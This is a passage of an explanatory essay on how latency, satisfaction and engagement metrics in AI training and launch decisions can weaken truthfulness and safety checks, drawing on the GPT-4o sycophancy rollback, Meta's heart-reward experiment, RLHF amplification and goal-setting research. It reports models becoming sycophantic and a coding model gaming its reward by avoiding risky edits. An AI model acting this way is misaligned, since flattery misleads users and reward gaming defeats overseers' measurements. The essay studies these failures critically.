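# How speed and user satisfaction metrics affect honesty and safety practices in AI teams

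## What do AI teams measure, and where do the measurements take effect?

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to write answers to questions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build chatbots and coding assistants on these models, and they often replace the models with new versions. To decide whether a new version is better, their teams measure how long users wait, how users react to answers, how many people come back, and how the model does on tests of knowledge and safety. Teams can record how long an answer took or whether the user pressed a thumbs-up button without checking the answer, but somebody has to look it up to learn whether it was true. The concern is that teams that reward models or staff for the easily collected figures end up releasing less truthful models or testing them less, even if nobody intends it.

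### The figures and the terms

Latency is the time a user waits for an answer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, cut latency by 10.3% with a new version of its Composer model. Latency depends partly on reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses to think before it answers. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8, took 8.8 minutes per task at medium effort and 17.7 minutes at maximum effort.

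A satisfaction score is calculated from users' reactions to answers, such as how often they click thumbs-up or which of two answers they choose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. About one message in a thousand receives a heart.

Daily active users are the people who use a product on a given day, and companies often treat their number as a measure of success. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* cites record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of growth. Retention measures whether users come back after a set interval. Han and colleagues count a user as retained if they are still active between 8 and 14 days after their first day of use. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company does not measure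 success by time spent, but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return suggests that the product was useful. That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because people also return to products that flatter them.

Teams also track release dates, the days when new versions are due to reach users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Teams can weigh all these measures against the results of safety and accuracy tests. A safety test might record how often a model gives unsafe answers to prompts written to provoke them; the unmodified model in Meta's experiment did so 11.4% of the time. An accuracy test might consist of mathematics problems with known solutions.

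The vocabulary of truthfulness needs more care, because everyday speech runs several of these ideas together. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Being right | A model gives the correct year of a treaty |
| Honesty | Not asserting what the model has reason to think false, and not overstating its confidence | A model offers a year for the treaty and adds that it is unsure |
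| Hallucination | A false statement that a model presents as fact | A model cites a court case that does not exist |
| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or sound judgement | A model praises a hopeless business plan because its owner is proud of it |
| Abstention | Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know" | A model says that it cannot identify a medicine from the description |
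| Truthfulness audit | A planned check of a sample of a model's answers for false, misleading or overconfident statements | Reviewers check 500 answers from one week against reference works |
| Verified hallucination count | The number of false statements in a sample, each confirmed against evidence by a checker whose own error rate is known | Reviewers who err in 2% of trial cases confirm 31 false statements in the 500 answers |
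| Launch gate | A condition that a model must meet before release, whatever its other scores | A company holds back any model with a higher count than its predecessor |

A model can be honest but inaccurate, as when it gives a wrong year and says it is guessing. It can also be accurate by luck while claiming certainty it has no grounds for. Sycophancy varies considerably with the subject of the conversation, so an average over all conversations would hide these differences. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described both subjects as exceptions.

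### One update, from training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public description of how a company moves a chatbot update from training to release. The company published it in May, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Engineers start an update with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and first train it on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, the training system scores them, and the engineers' software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI uses several at once to measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published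 statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weight engineers give each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, since adding a signal weakens the influence of existing ones. OpenAI also tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them, so the combined version can behave in ways that none of the separate tests revealed.

The candidate model then goes through offline evaluations, which test it on fixed sets of prompts without live users. These cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", staff experienced in designing model behaviour also spend time talking to the model to catch what the automated tests miss.

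AI teams also run safety evaluations, but in early 2025 the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. Correctness was one of several signals in training, but it was not a condition for launch. In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch.

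If the candidate still looks promising, the company runs a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and analysts compare their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many versions of the April 2025 update and released to users only the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. Users' reactions and return visits then helped the company choose among those versions.

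Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, calls these evaluation stages standard practice at AI companies. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI would check hundreds of separate signals before a release. He also thinks that engineers tend to trust what they can measure over a tester's unease, and that having so many measurements makes it easy for them to believe the set is complete. This is one well-informed observer's judgement, but it fits the April 2025 release, which OpenAI went ahead with because test results and user reactions were good, even though some expert testers thought the model felt wrong.

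### Three places where a metric can act

A metric can affect what users receive only through how a team uses it. The team can use it as a reward signal in training, as evidence in a launch decision, or as a goal by which managers judge their staff.

Meta's experiment with hearts shows most plainly how a measurement can take effect through training. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher, though this does not establish that pleasing answers made people stay. They then trained a separate model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, and used its predictions as a reward signal alongside those for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts, and kept the weights on helpfulness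 and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

With real users, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% in the version with the smaller weight and by 28% in the version with the larger weight. The starting rate was about 0.1%, so the larger gain amounts to roughly 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively. The version with the larger weight also began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, because farewells had tended to receive hearts in the training data. No one at Meta decided that the chatbot should do this; once a metric is used as a reward signal, it changes behaviour without anyone having to interpret it.

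The same prediction could inform a launch decision. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that A/B tests later recorded. Han and colleagues conclude that a team could use the score to block any release that would please users less, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual correctness and safety. When a team uses the score this way, people decide whether to launch, either directly or through a rule they wrote, and they can overrule the score.

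A launch decision can be about a setting rather than a new model, so latency measurements can change the answers people get even when the model stays the same. In March 2026 Anthropic kept the same model in its coding assistant but lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic restored the high setting in April after complaints.

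There is much less public evidence about staff goals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, sent all employees an urgent message about competition. It linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Citing two people with knowledge of the matter, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk championed "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting at xAI, his AI company. The metric measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Neither investigation reports that anyone's performance review, bonus or promotion depended on these metrics.

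Lambert, however, wrote in May 2025 that the leading people he had talked to who train model behaviour at AI laboratories were not thinking about retention at all. The two accounts are compatible. Executives may set a target for users while the researcher who adjusts reward signals thinks about refusals and coding, and the target may reach that researcher only through the choice of which candidate wins the A/B test. But on this evidence, the claim that AI staff cut corners because their pay depends on engagement is a guess.

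### Ratings arrive before errors do

The figures also differ in how soon they reach the team. A server records latency the moment it sends an answer. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version of its code-completion model and collect the data for the next round of training. For Composer, its larger coding model, users' reactions arrive within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

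Users do not discover false answers on such a predictable schedule. People mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, so they often cannot easily recognise a confident false answer. Someone who acts on bad tax advice may find out when the tax office writes months later, or may never connect the letter with the chatbot. Few people would then return to the old conversation to press thumbs-down, so any positive rating they gave at the time stays in the data.

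The hearts at Meta give some support to this reasoning. Among the answers that received hearts, Han and colleagues found factual answers that users perceived as correct, which may not have been correct. Their prediction model was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses. This is unsurprising, because they labelled every answer without a heart as zero, whether it was a falsehood that nobody noticed or a sound answer that nobody reacted to. Still, hearts are an unusually narrow signal. They cluster in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add them to end a conversation. A thumbs-down may carry more information about errors, and OpenAI says that it usually means something went wrong. Hearts also don't show how often users notice false answers.

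Programming is a partial exception, because bad code tends to fail in front of the person who asked for it. Cursor tracks whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, and both measures improved in the same trial that shortened the wait. Jackson and colleagues argue that users with real work to do are harder to fool than an artificial test, so a model's attempts to earn reward by cheating show up as something like bug reports. In one case they describe, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. But the company's own monitoring caught this, when the rate of edits fell. The argument is also much weaker for questions about history or medicine, where a wrong answer doesn't cause a visible failure.

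Even in programming, a loss of quality can take weeks to establish. Anthropic's change to reasoning effort shortened waits immediately, and the company reversed it 34 days later. From 26 March, a bug in a separate change, also meant to reduce waiting, made the assistant forgetful and repetitive for some users. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. A team that decides on a release after a short trial therefore has nearly complete information about speed and ratings, but knows only about the kinds of errors its testers looked for. OpenAI acknowledged part of this difficulty in August 2025, when it said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

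Two claims need testing. The first is that rewarding speed and user satisfaction leads models to assert more than they have grounds for, or teams to check less before release. To support it, a study would have to show that truthfulness or testing gets worse as these metrics are given more weight, not just that users enjoy flattery. The second claim is that rewarding verified truthfulness corrects the problem. This could be false even if the first claim is true. For example, a model might lower its hallucination count by refusing to answer, or managers might receive the audit and still launch on the planned date.

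## Why might rewarding speed or satisfaction reduce caution?

Economists have studied this question in jobs where an employer can measure only part of the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks. Its examples include a teacher whose pupils' test scores reflect basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and a factory worker whose output is easier to measure by quantity than by quality. An engineer preparing a chatbot update is in a similar position, because managers can see whether the update came out on time and how users rated it, but not how carefully the engineer looked for false answers.

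In this model, rewards affect how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. A reward for one task can therefore take effort away from another, even if the worker thinks both are important.

### A worker with two tasks

Suppose an engineer puts effort s into speed and effort a into caution, and the resulting tiredness and lost time add up to ½(a² + s²) + 0.5as. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring and time-consuming than the one before. The last term makes each task harder the more effort goes into the other. For example, an engineer who has spent all day shortening response times has little energy left for checking answers.

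The engineer also cares about caution for its own sake, and values it at 1 per unit. The company pays p per unit of speed and q per unit of caution, where "pay" can stand for promotion or praise as well as money. All these numbers are invented. The engineer chooses s and a to make this total as large as possible:

ps + (1 + q)a − ½(a² + s²) − 0.5as

One more unit of speed brings the engineer p and costs s + 0.5a, so the engineer keeps adding speed until the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to caution, which gives two conditions:

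s + 0.5a = p

a + 0.5s = 1 + q

Subtracting half of the first condition from the second gives 0.75a = 1 + q − 0.5p. Subtracting half of the second from the first gives 0.75s = p − 0.5(1 + q). The table shows the results for four sets of payments.

| Payment for speed (p) | Payment for caution (q) | Effort on speed (s) | Effort on caution (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
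| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The engineer values caution equally in the first and third rows. But with 2 units of effort going into speed, even a little caution adds a burden of 0.5 × 2 = 1 per unit, which equals its value to the engineer. When the company also pays 1 for caution, the engineer puts more effort into caution than at the start, and effort on speed falls from 2 to 1.33.

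These results depend on the term 0.5as. Without it, the engineer would put 1 unit into caution however much the company paid for speed. If the term were negative, so that work on one task made the other easier, rewarding speed would increase caution. This could happen in a team that automates its accuracy tests, because the team could then check more answers and still release sooner. In the model, rewarding speed therefore reduces caution only where the two tasks compete for the same time and attention, which seems most likely just before a release date.

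### Why it matters how well a company can measure caution

Paying for caution works only if the company can measure it. If checkers count false statements in a sample of twenty answers, the count depends heavily on which twenty they draw, so an engineer's pay would depend partly on luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the company has to offer a higher basic wage to make up for it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the risk costs ½vq², where q is how strongly pay depends on the measure and v is the worker's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the measure's errors.

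Suppose a unit of speed is worth 2 to the company, a unit of caution is worth 1, and the company measures speed exactly. The company must pay the engineer enough to stay, so it bears the engineer's costs. One more unit of caution costs it q for effort and vq for added risk. At the best payment, this total equals the value of that unit, so q + vq = 1 and q = 1/(1 + v).

One more unit of speed costs the engineer p in effort and makes caution harder. By the second condition above, the company would have to raise q by 0.5 to keep caution at the same level. That adds 0.5vq to the cost of risk, so the best payment for speed is p = 2 − 0.5vq.

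With an exact measure of caution, v is 0 and the company should pay 2 for speed and 1 for caution. If v is 1, the best payments fall to 1.75 for speed and 0.5 for caution. If the company has no usable measure of caution, it should pay 1.5 for speed and nothing for caution. The engineer then still puts 0.33 into caution, but would put in none if paid 2 for speed. A company that can't tell how careful its engineers are should therefore reward speed less, even if it can measure speed perfectly.

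Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider workers who can shift effort between tasks without making the work harder or easier overall. If one task is essential but impossible to measure, and the worker will do some work without a bonus, the best contract is a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common. The owner cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would put both at risk.

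Employers can also change the job itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to a second worker, with weaker ones. Employers can also replace rewards with restrictions on what workers may do, such as a launch gate.

Some of the evidence for the model comes from studies of sales staff. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. The model predicts this, but the finding shows only which arrangements firms chose, not how the staff would have behaved under others.

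### Neglect, gaming and selection

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that a measure becomes less informative once it is a target. The management scholar Steven Kerr described a related problem the same year in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B." One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward professors for research.

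Kerr's problem can arise even when the measure remains accurate. If a university starts rewarding professors for the number of articles they publish, the count is still correct, but the professors have less time for students. Goodhart's law, by contrast, describes a change in the relation between a measure and what it is supposed to indicate.

Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. An AI company might reward its engineers for speed and assume that professional pride will keep them careful. In the worked example, a payment of 0.5 for speed does no harm, but at a payment of 1 the engineer puts a third less effort into caution. Whether the approach works therefore depends on how strong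 the reward is compared with the engineer's own motives, and a company would need some measure of caution to know when the reward was too strong.

Rewarding an incomplete measure can do harm in three different ways:

- **Neglect:** people spend less time on work that the measure leaves out. An engineer might skip a check for false answers to meet a release date, while reporting the date and the skipped check honestly.
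- **Gaming:** people raise the figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. A team could ask for ratings only after conversations that are likely to have gone well.
- **Selection:** a team tries many versions of a product and keeps the one with the best score, which may owe its score to a flaw in the measure. Nobody has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen.

Selection is the least obvious of these. Suppose a team has ten candidate models, and users' ratings are the sum of usefulness and charm, which are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. On average, the candidate with the highest rating will be about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above the mean in both usefulness and charm. The team gets an unusually charming model without having looked for one, but it also gets a more useful model, so choosing by ratings is not harmful in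 itself. Truthfulness suffers only if the candidates that users like best tend to be less truthful. Experiments on sycophancy try to establish whether they are.

Training on a reward signal can have the same effect as selection, as it did when Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving.

### Experiments on goals and misreporting

Several experiments show that goals can lead people to neglect parts of a task. In a 1990 study by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph for a college brochure that contained both grammatical mistakes and blatant content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given a specific goal of correcting one. In a 1992 study by Gilliland and Landis, participants choosing stocks had goals for both quantity and quality, and sacrificed quality when both goals were difficult.

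*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether goals also lead people to misreport their work. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make words from seven letters. The researchers told 57 of the students to do their best and gave 44 a goal of nine words per round. The remaining 53 had the same goal and were offered $2 for each round in which they reached it. Nine words was a difficult goal, at the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study.

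Afterwards, the students checked their own words in a dictionary and reported for each round whether they had made at least nine. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their words and their reports into separate sealed boxes. But each student's final set of letters was unique and appeared on both documents, so the researchers could match the two without knowing who the student was.

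Of the students who were asked only to do their best, 10.5% falsely claimed success at least once, compared with 22.7% of those with an unpaid goal and 30.2% of those with a paid goal. False claims were most common after a near miss. When students had made eight words, they claimed nine or more in 15% of cases without a goal, 34% with an unpaid goal and 48% with a paid one. Carelessness does not explain the pattern, because careless students should have understated their results as often as they overstated them, and the errors of students with goals were mostly in their own favour.

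The goals also did little to improve performance. The average number of valid words was 5.5 without a goal, 5.8 with an unpaid goal and 6.2 with a paid one, and these differences were not statistically significant. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the one-minute limit is partly responsible, because goals usually help by making people persist longer.

The difference between paid and unpaid goals was not significant either, and the researchers concluded that goals can encourage false reports even when people are not paid for meeting them. This would matter for AI companies, where there is little public evidence that pay depends on user numbers. However, the evidence on unpaid goals is thin, and much weaker than the evidence on paid goals. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. The result for unpaid goals narrowly passed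 the usual significance threshold (p = 0.048) but would have missed it on a two-sided test.

The students also believed that nobody could trace their reports. Schweitzer and colleagues say that goals may not significantly increase misreporting when people's work is more visible and others hold them accountable. The experiment is therefore most relevant to teams that report their own test results to managers who never see the underlying data, especially when a result falls just short of a target.

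Employees sometimes falsify figures on a much larger scale. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes the 2014 scandal at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides medical care to US military veterans. Its leaders had an ambitious goal for waiting lists and met it by creating a fake list.

### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) draws on such cases to argue that managers set goals too readily. It compares goals to a prescription medicine, which can work well but needs careful dosing and supervision. The side effects it lists are neglect of whatever the goal leaves out, dishonesty, excessive risk-taking, damage to an organisation's culture and a loss of interest in the work for its own sake.

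Ordóñez and colleagues' closest parallel to a rushed product release is the Ford Pinto, a small car developed in the late 1960s. Ford's goal was a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for sale in 1970. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, managers at many levels signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, including one of the fuel tank, and the car could catch fire in a collision. Ford was also under pressure from competitors, so this retrospective account cannot show what the managers would have done without the goal.

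Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, psychologists whose research did much to establish the benefits of goals, replied the same year. According to CBS News, they complained of over-reliance on anecdotes and poor scholarship. They pointed out that they had been among the first to warn of the dangers of goals. They accepted that the word experiment had linked goals with cheating, but asked whether this was typical. By 1990 they had reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal-setting, the vast majority of which concerned its benefits.

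In a 2009 rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues agreed that the finding was not typical. They argued that most goal experiments give participants no opportunity to cheat or neglect something important, and so could not have detected these effects. They also accepted that anecdotes don't prove causes, and that laboratory experiments are poor at measuring how large an effect would be in a real organisation.

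The rejoinder is right that hundreds of studies of one outcome reveal little about outcomes nobody measured. But Locke and Latham's question about frequency is still unanswered, because a collection of scandals doesn't show how many companies set similar goals without harm.

The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. Locke and Latham had written in 2006 that harder goals improve performance if people are committed to the goal, able to reach it and free of conflicting goals. An engineer who has to release an update on Friday and make sure it is truthful may well have conflicting goals, so this finding doesn't establish that a harder goal would improve the engineer's performance.

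### When users' reactions mislead

The experiments above concern people who know their targets, but selecting by a metric can go wrong even without that pressure. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug caused some users to see very poor search results. The number of different searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

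These figures improved because the product had become worse. Users who did not find what they wanted had reason to search again, and they clicked on advertisements because the search results were so poor. If Microsoft had chosen between the two versions on these figures alone, it would have kept the bug. The fault was obvious to anyone who looked at the results, but it would be much harder to notice that a chatbot had become slightly more willing to guess.

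In a blog post about the Bing case, Greg Linden (2012) recalled that Amazon had actually made a similar mistake. Pop-up advertisements won the company's A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. They stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that the ads were reducing customers' long-term happiness and Amazon's revenue. Longer tests can therefore correct some mistaken choices, but they help less when customers never discover the harm, as often happens with false answers.

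Medicine offers a closer comparison, because patients, like people who ask a chatbot for advice, often can't judge the quality of what they receive. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) studied 51,946 adults who took part in a US national survey between 2000 and 2007. For 36,428 of them, the researchers also had records of deaths through 2006. They compared the quarter of patients who were most satisfied with their care with the quarter who were least satisfied.

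The most satisfied patients used emergency departments less, but their odds of hospital admission were 12% higher. Their total health spending was 8.8% higher, and their prescription drug spending was 9.1% higher. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, their risk of death was 26% higher (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm. But the study didn't assign patients to more or less satisfying doctors, so other explanations remain open. For example, seriously ill people may receive more attention and rate their care highly because of it. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a letter to the journal that published the study, suggested several methodological reasons why the association might be spurious.

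The physician Brenda Sirovich raised a more specific objection, quoted in the online discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction*. She found it worrying that the difference in deaths was so much larger than the differences in more immediate outcomes, such as the 12% difference in hospital admissions. If unnecessary treatment caused the deaths, we would expect a large difference in treatment too. This is a strong objection, but the confidence interval is wide, so the true difference in deaths could be much smaller than 26%.

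In comments reported by The Hospitalist, Fenton and colleagues said that nobody fully understands what drives patient satisfaction, and that overemphasizing it could cause unintended harm. Their study is reasonable evidence that satisfied patients are not necessarily healthier, but weak evidence that satisfying patients raises their risk of death. It did not test what happens when hospitals reward doctors for high ratings.

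### Measuring how much staff use AI

In 2025 and 2026, Meta and Amazon tracked how much their employees used AI tools. Employees inflated their figures, and the companies dropped the metrics. Such metrics are easy to game because employees can raise their numbers by giving an AI tool work that nobody needs.

Meta denied that the labels it gave employees for their AI use counted in performance reviews. Even if that is true, employees may have wanted to look good to colleagues or suspected that managers would notice. The results for unpaid goals in the word experiment weakly support this explanation. The AI-use metrics recorded how much employees used AI, not how fast they released products or how satisfied users were, and inflating them wastes computing power without necessarily making any product less truthful. This inflation is evidence that staff at large technology companies will game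 a figure their employer tracks, but not that they will neglect safety checks to improve it.

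## Do users rate honest answers lower?

Satisfaction scores can make a model less truthful only if users prefer some false or flattering answers to honest ones and training or selection then makes those answers more common. Most research on this question concerns sycophancy. When a user states a mistaken belief, the model can agree with it or correct it, so researchers can measure which response people prefer and which becomes more common after training.

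In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people comparing two answers to the same prompt were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even when the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. Companies use such comparisons to train chatbots. Engineers train a second model, known as a preference model or reward model, to predict people's choices, and use its predictions as a reward signal for the chatbot. The study also found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

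People who value truth can still make these choices when an answer has an agreeable tone and they don't notice that it is false. But the finding would matter little if a slight preference for agreement made the trained model only slightly more agreeable.

### How training enlarges a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training can have a much larger effect than the preference behind it. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described above.

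The argument concerns prompts that contain a false belief, such as a user's claim that a medicine is safe in pregnancy when it isn't. Some of the model's possible answers agree with the user, and the rest correct the mistake.

Training first turns people's choices between answers into rewards. Under a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, people choose one answer over another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If people choose an answer that agrees with them over one that corrects them 55% of the time, the reward for the agreeing answer must be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

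Engineers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The number β measures how strongly they pursue reward relative to this penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The share of answers that agree with the false belief therefore changes by:

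p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the original share of agreeing answers. The average of e^(βr) in the original model is m₁ for agreeing answers, m₀ for correcting answers and Z for all answers. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ exceeds m₀.

The numbers in this example and the table are invented. Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer gets a reward of about 0.20, and every correcting answer gets a reward of 0. If β is 5, then m₁ is (0.55/0.45)⁵, or about 2.73, and m₀ is 1. Z is 0.2 × 2.73 + 0.8 × 1, or about 1.35. The share of agreeing answers rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.73 / 1.35, from 20% to about 41%. The table shows the results for other values of β, and for people who prefer corrections by the same small margin.

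| Strength of training (β) | Agreeing answers if people choose agreement 55% of the time | Agreeing answers if people choose correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |

With β at 10, training on a preference for agreement that is only slightly above 50% more than triples the share of agreeing answers. Training amplifies a slight preference for correction in the same way, so the method itself isn't biased towards flattery.

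The effect also depends on how often the original model agreed with the false belief. If it did so only once in a thousand answers, training with β at 5 would raise that to fewer than three in a thousand. The danger is greater on questions where the model already gives a mixture of answers.

Whether training makes a model agree with users more or less depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose that for 90% of possible corrections, people choose agreement 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so clear that people choose them over agreement 99% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of all comparisons, but corrections have the higher average reward, so training makes the model agree less.

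Teams can also use a reward model without further training. They generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. In the example, at least one of four answers agrees with the user 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). When one does, best-of-N always keeps an agreeing answer, however small the difference in reward, because every agreeing answer has a slightly higher reward than every correcting one.

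Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 correct ones, then scored them with the reward models.

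Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers used best-of-N, sycophancy rose on these prompts as they generated more answers, but fell on the others. An average over all prompts could therefore look acceptable while sycophancy was getting worse on a third of them.

The researchers told a model to write the experiment's answers in one direction or the other, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for answers a chatbot would give without such instructions. The formula also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect training. It explains how amplification can happen, but a company would have to measure its own reward model to know whether it does.

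Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since people tend to favour answers that match their mistaken beliefs. If so, thumbs-up clicks are a riskier reward signal than independent raters' judgements, because the person clicking is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the advantage of agreeing answers and keep their share at 20%. This prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them, which is hard when users only hint at what they think.

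### Warm models make more mistakes

Users may also reward friendliness. In the earlier example of ten candidate models, choosing a charming model did no damage because charm was independent of usefulness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth and accuracy are also independent.

Researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and compared each model with its original version. The tests used 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, and 125 on conspiracy theories.

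The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 on medical questions, and by 7.4 on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

The gap was larger when the user seemed to need comfort. When a message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points above that of the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 points when the message combined a false belief with an emotion.

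Retraining can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so the researchers also trained three of the models on responses in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but controlling for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Something about the warm style therefore probably caused the extra errors, although the warm and cold responses may also have differed in other ways.

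Most of the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A team that relied on those tests before launch would have missed the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train on user ratings or test whether people preferred the warm models. Their result therefore supports only part of the case against satisfaction scores. If users rate warm answers higher, optimizing for those ratings may make models less truthful even when users don't prefer false answers. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The researchers also say other ways of making a model warm might not have the same effect, and suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

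### How people rate flattering advice

Personal advice is a harder test for ratings, because users have a stake in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read an AI-written reply that either approved of the behaviour or criticised it.

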